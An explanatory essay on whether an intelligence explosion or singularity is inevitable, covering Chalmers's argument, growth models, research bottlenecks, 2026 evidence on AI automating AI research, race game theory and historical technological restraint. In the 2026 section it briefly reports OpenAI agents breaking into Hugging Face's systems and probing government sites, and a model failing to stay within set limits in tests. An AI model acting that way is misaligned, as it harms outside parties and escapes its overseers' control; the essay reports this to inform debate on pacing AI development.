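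The second premise requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Emulation supports the first premise but does not establish the second by itself. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. It also produced the leading AI systems of 2026, which makes the second premise look stronger than it did in 2010.

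The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

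Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". He quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but faster hardware could still shorten each generation, so Chalmers expects the last step to come soon.

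Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, so it does not require a single quantity called intelligence. But other abilities that people care about, such as curing diseases or keeping the peace, will grow only if they are linked to the one that improves itself.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

A defeater, in Chalmers's definition, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He names four:

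- Disasters, such as a global war, or an accident that AI systems themselves cause.
- Limited resources, such as energy or money.
- Disinclination. People might lose the wish to build AI, or AI+ systems might judge that successors would not be in their interest.
- Active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

The first two are situational defeaters and the last two are motivational. Chalmers thinks the motivational ones are the most likely, though he considers it far from obvious that any will occur.

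He avoids defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial. But he admits that resource limits are a borderline case. If chips run short, one could say that AI had the capacity to improve itself but lacked the means, or that it never had the capacity.

Other obstacles would make a premise false. Chalmers calls some of these structural: human intelligence may be near the upper limit, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish. He thinks diminishing returns are the most serious. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that improves itself is not linked to the abilities people care about.

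Chalmers's argument therefore supports conditional inevitability, and only to the extent that his premises are true. He calls the case "prima facie" (good on first inspection) and concludes that people should take the hypothesis very seriously. Prinz (2013) reads him as saying that superintelligence is likely "but not quite inevitable". The argument can't support strong inevitability, because people's choices could produce either motivational defeater. In September 2026, for example, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged slower development (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

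An advocate could reply that human reluctance won't matter once somebody creates a single AI+ that greatly values creating still greater AI. Chalmers agrees that a singularity may then be inevitable if this system is the first AI+, but if others already exist, they may be able to control it. The reply also applies only if somebody builds the system, so at most it shows that people would lose their choice once it was built.

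### A case without exponential trends

In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligence, argued for a similar conclusion from fewer assumptions. They did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technology grows exponentially, or even that progress in AI would speed up. They weighed things that could slow research, such as the end of Moore's law or the collapse of society, against things that could speed it up, such as better algorithms and commercial incentives. They concluded there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100.

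They also thought there was a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow, because digital minds have advantages over brains. A program can run on more hardware, while a brain's size is limited by the skull. Electronic signals travel far faster than nerve impulses. Engineers can edit a program and test the result. Above all, they can copy an expert program as soon as they have a computer to run it on, whereas a human expert takes some 25 years to raise and train.

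This case doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, because one jump in the number and speed of researchers could be enough. It does require enough computers, and research must go faster with more researchers. Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only a substantial chance and then a good chance, which is well short of inevitability.

### The growth equation

A simple equation makes these disagreements more precise:

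dI/dt = c × I^r

I is the capability of AI systems, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and c sets the initial pace. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Doubling capability makes progress 1.4 times as fast when r is 0.5, twice as fast when r is 1, and 2.8 times as fast when r is 1.5. The same equation was used to test Kurzweil's assumptions about knowledge.

Suppose that I is 1 at the start and c is 0.1 a year.

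| r | Capability after 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite |

If r is 0.5, AI keeps improving itself forever, but its growth falls from 10 percent a year to 5 percent once capability has quadrupled. If r is 1, growth stays at 10 percent a year, and a thousandfold increase takes 69 years. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises until something outside the equation stops it. AI improves AI in all three cases, but growth speeds up only in the last.

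Two opposing effects determine r. More capable systems do more research, which raises r, but easy discoveries come first, which lowers it. If research effort grows in proportion to I while difficulty grows with the square root of I, r is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The proportionality thesis corresponds to r = 1 if each generation takes equally long to build.

The jump that Muehlhauser and Salamon expected would change c instead of r. Suppose r is only 0.5, but copying increases research effort a hundredfold and raises c from 0.1 to 10. Capability then reaches 36 after one year instead of a century. A singularity could therefore happen without an explosion if the extra researchers had everything they needed for their work.

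### Do good ideas run out?

The best-known evidence on the difficulty of discovery comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. The paper defines research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the research effort. In the United States as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity in that field halved roughly every ten years.

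In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) bases one of five objections on these findings. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He concedes that AI would be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but argues that new ideas would become harder to find for AI too.

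Thorstad is right that research productivity would still fall if AI replaced human researchers. It falls because discoveries use up the easy ideas, so faster research would make it fall faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, productivity might halve in 16 months instead of 13 years. The outcome depends on whether each discovery adds more to research capacity than it takes from the stock of easy ideas.

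Bloom's figures are not a full answer to that, because most of them come from fields without this feedback. A new drug does not help chemists design the next one. Chips are a closer comparison, since engineers use computers to design them, and research productivity still fell steeply. But those computers did only part of the work, and people still had to choose what to try. The fall in chip research productivity is therefore some evidence against r above 1, but not strong evidence about AI that does the whole job.

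Thorstad's other objections concern the scale of the growth:

- The claim of sustained exponential or faster growth is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- One bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Physical limits will eventually apply. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

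The last objection depends on how ability is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above another is expected to score about ten points for each point the other scores, and a player rated 800 above is expected to score about a hundred. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in this ratio. Chalmers anticipated the problem. He conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is another on which it fails, so he required a measure that fits people's ordinary idea of intelligence. Neither he nor Thorstad supplies one, though Thorstad can reply that whoever predicts the explosion should supply it.

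Thorstad is more convincing against the positive arguments. He points out that Chalmers's comparison with Turing is a single case, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Bostrom assumed in *Superintelligence* that improvement gets easier in proportion to capability. This makes r equal to 2 if design effort also grows in proportion to capability. In his model, capability becomes infinite after 18 months. He supported the assumption with Moore's law, supposing that chips had improved under roughly constant effort, but that effort rose eighteenfold.

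Thorstad argues against a demanding hypothesis, in which machines become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Objections about eventual limits are weaker against a more modest version, in which AI becomes clearly better than people at most research and thousands of copies are put to work on it. That could transform human life within a few decades even if r then fell below 1.

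### What engineers cannot copy

Copies of a program need chips, electricity, data and experiments. Thorstad illustrates the effect of a bottleneck with an algorithm in which only nine-tenths of the work can be sped up. If that part runs a hundred times as fast, the whole algorithm runs about nine times as fast, and no further improvement to that part can make the whole more than ten times as fast. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, human review of code became the new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, The Decoder reported.

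Experiments may be a tighter limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power for experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. Researchers who share a fixed supply of chips may mostly wait for each other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One of their two models implied that it can do so easily, and the other that it can't, so the question remains open.

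Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an extreme case with C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect.

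An advocate can answer that more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. Thorstad expected the end of Moore's law to slow AI down, but companies have so far kept up the growth of computing power by buying more chips. This feedback is slower than software improvement because it requires building factories and power stations. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself. Fully automating production, so that machines could build more machines, would raise growth dramatically.

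Bottlenecks can also turn an explosion into a spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a component that already runs at 50 percent efficiency and so can improve only twofold. In the growth equation, suppose r is 1.5 until capability reaches 10, which takes almost 14 years, and then falls to 0.5 with no sudden change in the speed of growth. Capability then reaches 40 at year 20, when it would otherwise have become infinite, and about 128 at year 30. A fortyfold increase could still change the world, depending on what the number measures.

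### How strong the feedback is in 2026

AI systems now do a large part of AI research. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records.

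Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. OpenAI reported a similar change the same month. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

These figures measure use rather than speed. If the 26 percent were a share of researchers' time and Claude did that part instantly, their work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Progress could speed up more than that if researchers used the saved time to try things they would otherwise never have attempted. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

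Benchmarks have the same limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 percent of published research results on one test in 2024 to almost all of them fifteen months later. The company acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. In a more direct comparison, Claude and human researchers chose between possible next steps in research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

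Companies often ask their staff how much faster they work with AI, but the answers are unreliable. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked faster. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, criticising its sample size, questions and framing. METR also objected that the report neglected the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

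Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful estimate of the feedback in September 2026. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", since some people use it for any feedback and others only for full automation. They ask instead whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, which is the question of whether r is above 1. Their calculation has three links:

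1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled every year, so 1 percent more effort has brought about 1 percent better algorithms.
2. Fifteen percent better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about one point.
3. One more point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent, or the next gain will be smaller than the last.

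The third link is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

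The result depends heavily on the first link. Some estimates that count every stage of training put the improvement of algorithms at tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using tenfold in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 7 percent a point, which the fourfold claim would exceed. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, works out at about 4 percent and falls short of both thresholds. But research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes, in which case each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to its internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

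Two of the economists wrote in METR (2026)'s research notes in July that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They listed many possible bottlenecks but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. According to their paper, an acceleration in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities. This is Chalmers's correlation obstacle in economic terms, since AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper while remaining mediocre at running a hospital.

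*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the gain in research productivity from each improvement, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements amplify each other from one generation of AI to the next. This makes the singularity's threshold more like the literal critical value in a phase transition, although the amplification need not last. Watching how fast AI improves may not reveal whether the threshold has been crossed.

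In Burtsev's model, extra money and researchers can produce rapid progress while the number stays below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The time needed to develop each generation also limits the speed of progress. If the number is 1.5 and each generation takes six months, an advantage can't double in much less than ten months, however many chips a company has. As progress gets harder, the number can drop below 1 again.

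The industry as a whole may also cross the threshold even if no single company does. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 on their own, and each improvement in one also feeds into the other with a strength of 0.4. Their combined number is 1.1, so progress amplifies itself across the two, though it would not in either one alone. A company could therefore measure its own feedback correctly and still be wrong about where the industry is heading.

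All these calculations assume that people will keep paying for chips and permitting data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. People can still interrupt the feedback by withholding money or permission, unless rivalry between companies and countries makes refusing too damaging.

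## The argument that competition makes it unstoppable

A common objection to withholding money or permission from AI research is that somebody else will go ahead anyway. Vinge added this objection to his case for inevitability in 1993. Fisher and Severini note that ten years earlier he had called the singularity inevitable without making any claim about how societies behave.

### Why a ban might only change who gets there first

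Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Passing a law against thinking machines, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected the same pressure to defeat safety rules, because rules strict enough to work would make a superhuman machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

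Part of the argument's strength is that a ban fails if even one country or company builds a superintelligence. If ten of them could build one and each had an independent 90 percent chance of obeying the ban, the chance that all ten obeyed would be only about 35 percent. But their choices would not be independent, because each would be more likely to hold back if it could see the others doing so. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show that no agreement could give countries and companies that assurance.

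Kurzweil thought progress unstoppable for a different reason. In his exchange with More, he wrote that the ethos of progress is too deeply ingrained in civilisation for anyone to halt it. His image of stones in a river refers to obstacles to "fairly narrow developments", such as a ban on one line of medical research, which scientists can get round by another route. A general halt to AI research would be more like a dam. The world wars he cites don't show that such a halt is impossible, because governments in those wars spent heavily to speed technology up.

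Bostrom proposed a more careful principle, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. A government can withhold funding from one field for decades, but instruments and general knowledge keep improving until even a tiny effort in that field succeeds. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult for any amount of research to achieve, or if people are able to develop it but never do.

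The conjecture sets no date, so a superintelligence that took ten thousand years to arrive would satisfy it. Bostrom also notes that people may gain a capability without using it. He does not rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. He allows that if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come much closer to determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their essay is about automation, not the singularity. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for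 work there. The company gains if readers conclude that resistance is pointless, so the essay's choice of examples deserves scrutiny.

Their main evidence is that separate people often invent the same thing. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Cases like these show that progress rarely depends on one inventor. But Hall and Héroult both worked in societies that wanted cheap aluminium, so such cases don't show that progress would continue if a whole society decided to stop it.

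Barnett and colleagues also claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They estimate that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Penicillin took longer to develop. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) notes that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

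Another of the essay's examples is the Aztecs, who had independently developed irrigation, currency and professional armies by the time Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. But they did not smelt iron, which people in the Old World had done for more than 2,500 years. So even if technology follows a fixed path, societies that share many of the same tools can be millennia apart in developing others.

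### The race as a game

Vinge's claim that someone else would go first is a claim about incentives, and game theory offers a way to check it. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, describes a simple race in which two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. If there is a catastrophe, both players lose 10, whoever caused it. Her rules give player A these average results, depending on how likely a catastrophe is once anybody builds:

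| What the players do | No risk | 50 percent risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

When there is no risk, A does better by building regardless of what B does. If B holds back, A gets 9 instead of 0, and if B builds, A gets −1 instead of −10. Building is therefore A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both build and get −1, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument depends on competition having this structure.

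When catastrophe is certain, holding back is the dominant strategy. Even if a reckless rival builds, A has no reason to build too, because A would lose 1 unit by building and be destroyed anyway.

At a 50 percent risk, A does best by holding back if B holds back and building if B builds. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Both players like mutual restraint best, but each will build if it expects the other to.

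Under the same rules, if p is the chance of catastrophe, building alone is worth 9 − 20p and building together is worth −1 − 10p. Holding back is still worth 0 if the other player also holds back and −10 if the other player builds. Building dominates as long as p is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent the players face a trust dilemma, and above 90 percent holding back dominates. Grace made up the numbers and stresses that real ones would put the boundaries elsewhere. A player who counted human extinction as a loss of 1,000 would refuse to build alone at a risk of about 1 percent.

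### When holding back becomes the better choice

Much of the disagreement about whether the race can end comes from leaving out some of these payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how hostile they are. In this model, a state that pauses alone to make its AI safer falls behind and becomes less secure, so all states race and the world stays in a high-risk equilibrium. The paper leaves shared catastrophe out of the formula because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. Some governments may well think this way. But if the weight is 1 and both states slow down by the same amount, neither loses any security, so even this formula gives them no reason to refuse a pause they could enforce.

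A danger that builds up over many decisions can also stay hidden in each one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. Against a safe rival, a developer earns 2.4 per round for unsafe work and 1 for safe work. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 2 for unsafe work and 0.6 for safe work. Unsafe work therefore earns more in each round whatever the rival does, and both developers earn more when both work unsafely than when both work safely. Over the whole race, two developers who always work safely can expect 59 each. Two who always work unsafely can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not wipe out their earnings. Once that risk exceeds about 13 percent, the unsafe pair does worse, although each developer made the better choice in every round.

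A smaller prize also weakens the incentive to race. In Grace's game at a 30 percent risk, building alone is worth 3, so building dominates. If the winner takes only 5 units instead of 10, building alone is worth −0.5, and the players face a trust dilemma. The size of the prize would depend on how fast AI improves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if capability leapt forward very quickly and undermined nuclear deterrence. With gradual progress, other states would keep up. But a sudden leap is also when the developer is most likely to lose control, and when a nuclear-armed rival has most reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished.

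Katzke and Futerman deliberately take those assumptions from people who favour racing. Their case for a trust dilemma depends on the danger being large for the winner too, so a reader who thinks that control will be easy can reject their conclusion.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the two states differ in strength. Each can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The cost of a catastrophe is a multiple of the value of winning safely. If it is ten times that value, a 15 percent risk already costs more than the prize is worth. Four situations can result:

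- Both states pause because the danger outweighs anything they could win.
- Both race, which is likeliest when they are almost level and the fear of being second is strongest.
- Either a joint pause or a joint race is stable, depending on whether they trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the weaker state races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last situation is awkward for supporters of a pause because it is a small-scale version of what Vinge predicted. Roussel and colleagues find that there is more room for a joint pause when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether either state could succeed. They think there is little room for one at present, but that it is growing as people come to see the danger as greater. Two of the seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence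 in October 2025. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

Verification (checking that a rival keeps its promises) helps in different ways in different games. In the trust dilemma at a 50 percent risk, A should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will. Inspectors who raised A's confidence from 60 to 90 percent would end the race. At a 20 percent risk, building alone is worth 5, so A would want to build even if it were certain that B was holding back. Inspectors then help only if B can respond in time. If B notices and builds too, A gets −3, so A does better by holding back when the chance of B responding this way is above about 63 percent. Vinge's hard takeoff, which would take only days, might leave B no time to respond.

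*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that limited, agreed checks and enforcement turn the race into a trust dilemma. It ranks mutual restraint above racing while the other side holds back, partly because cooperation may reduce the risk of war. Someone who values military superiority more highly could reverse that ranking, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma again. Nobody can measure these payoffs, so the models are more useful for identifying what the dispute depends on than for settling it.

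Katzke and Futerman thought verification feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. That was easier to believe in 2024, before companies sold models to the public that also do much of the companies' own AI research. An inspector would now struggle to tell a dangerous project from a commercial one. Inspectors could count chips and data centres more easily than they could judge what people use them for.

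Racing is not always the best response, even to a rival that races as hard as it can. Grace built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one of her examples, AI that does not reliably pursue its makers' aims has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even if the rival puts no effort into safety, the best strategy is to put all of one's own effort there, because making the likely winner's AI half safe is better than having a chance of winning with an unsafe one. This depends on the rival adopting the safety work, which a government or company in a hurry might not do.

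### Technologies that people have held back

Grace argues that people slow down valuable technologies all the time. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also cites nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning.

Some of these cases have stronger evidence than others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that the group had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that opposition to geoengineering will cost the world between 1 and 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Human genetic engineering and various weapons are on a separate list of plausible cases that nobody in the group had checked.

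Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint is easy when a substitute exists, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. They think the argument from competition should be tested on technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide, such as nuclear weapons. This restriction is fair, because the argument is about incentives and predicts little where they are weak. It also means that the many cases on Grace's list are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

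Human reproductive cloning is the most familiar example of restraint. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries have outlawed cloning a human baby, but the 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned person.

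Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample but add that a cloned child would take decades to give any country an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed. They have a point, because countries gave up very little by forgoing cloning. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and few parents want a copy of somebody. Editing human embryos is a slightly harder test of restraint, since it might one day produce healthier or abler citizens. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, China imprisoned him rather than treating his work as a national lead.

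Scientists paused work on recombinant DNA even though they badly wanted the technology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might create dangerous germs. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. Competitors can therefore stop together without a law or a police force. But this pause lasted only months, everybody expected it to end, and the field was small enough for its leaders to meet in one hall.

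The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for Vinge's argument. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the truth was not officially admitted until President Boris Yeltsin did so in 1992.

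Vinge would have predicted this, since the ban left the weapons to the side that cheated. But the cheating did not win the Cold War, and the Americans did not restart their own programme when they began to suspect it. They could tolerate a rival's cheating because their nuclear weapons deterred an attack. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, the side that kept its word would have no such protection.

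Nuclear weapons show that countries can hold back even from a technology that offers a large advantage. Nine countries have them, many more could have built them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Diplomacy limited their spread but came too late to prevent the first bomb. Similar restraint might not be enough for a singularity, because the first one may be all that matters.

Barnett and colleagues also call the printing press, British industrial machinery and strong encryption uncontrollable. A few people could copy or smuggle any of these. The most powerful AI models need huge data centres, which governments can find and switch off, although a thief could copy a finished model much as people copied encryption software. History refutes the general claim that people build whatever they can, but it provides no clear test of that claim for a technology that offers an overwhelming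 advantage, has no substitute and seriously endangers its own maker.

### Delaying, steering and preventing

A contributor to a debate on longtermism and law at Verfassungsblog asks whether the world could delay, or even relinquish, powerful but risky technologies. The answers may differ, because delay only requires people to hold back for a while, whereas relinquishing a technology requires that nobody ever develops it. The recombinant DNA pause was a delay, and cloning has been a long one that may or may not become permanent.

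Barnett and colleagues allow for delay but dismiss it, because they expect the technology to arrive in the end, as a stream reaches the valley floor. Suppose that a worldwide ban has a 10 percent chance of failing in each decade. It would have an even chance of lasting about 66 years and only a 12 percent chance of lasting two centuries. With a constant chance of failure, every ban fails eventually, as the completion conjecture would suggest. But 66 years is a long time to anyone alive now. Grace calls it a bad mental habit to assume that a temporary delay is worth nothing.

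The chance of failure need not stay constant either. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the Mechanize essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together, though it concedes that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent at present. If the risk of failure began at 10 percent a decade and halved every decade as institutions improved, the ban would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting for ever. It is uncertain whether coordination will improve like this, but determinism is true only if it doesn't.

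Steering means influencing which technologies come first, or in what form. The Asilomar rules did this by requiring more secure laboratories for dangerous experiments. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. Drago has his own interest as co-founder of an AI company, Workshop Labs, but his claim is modest. It is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture, since Bostrom agrees that funding can bring some capabilities sooner. People who could not prevent superintelligence might still ensure that methods for controlling it arrived first.

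### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies had strong reasons to race in 2026, but they held back several times. Their restraint was conditional, however. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Roussel and colleagues' model predicts, where a leader has room to be cautious and rivals race when they are nearly level.

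OpenAI stopped work without any agreement with its rivals. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks ("OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", Axios, August 2026). OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) says that its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of having further safeguards ("OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...", Associated Press, September 2026). Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports"). In tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits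 OpenAI set.

OpenAI could have made these decisions out of self-interest alone. A company whose model attacks outsiders faces lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so the builder bears some of the danger long before any superintelligence exists. In the race models, risk weakens competition in this way. But the August pause lasted only weeks before OpenAI restarted the work.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026) that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators.

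Their agreement does not show which game the companies are playing, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down. The games differ in whether a company would slow down once it could see that the others had. The promise of outside evaluators is at least a step towards letting companies see whether others have slowed down.

Governments offered less. CBS News, in "Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue" (September 2026), quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026) that after his summit with Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. A channel for reporting accidents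 falls far short of a joint pause, but it could still matter in a trust dilemma, where the obstacle is what each side expects of the other.

### Does believing in the race create it?

Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable helps make it so. Companies and states that are sure it is coming face immense pressure to have it first. If it does become inevitable, they write, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They hope that greater awareness of how hard it is to be sure would give governments and companies more room to choose.

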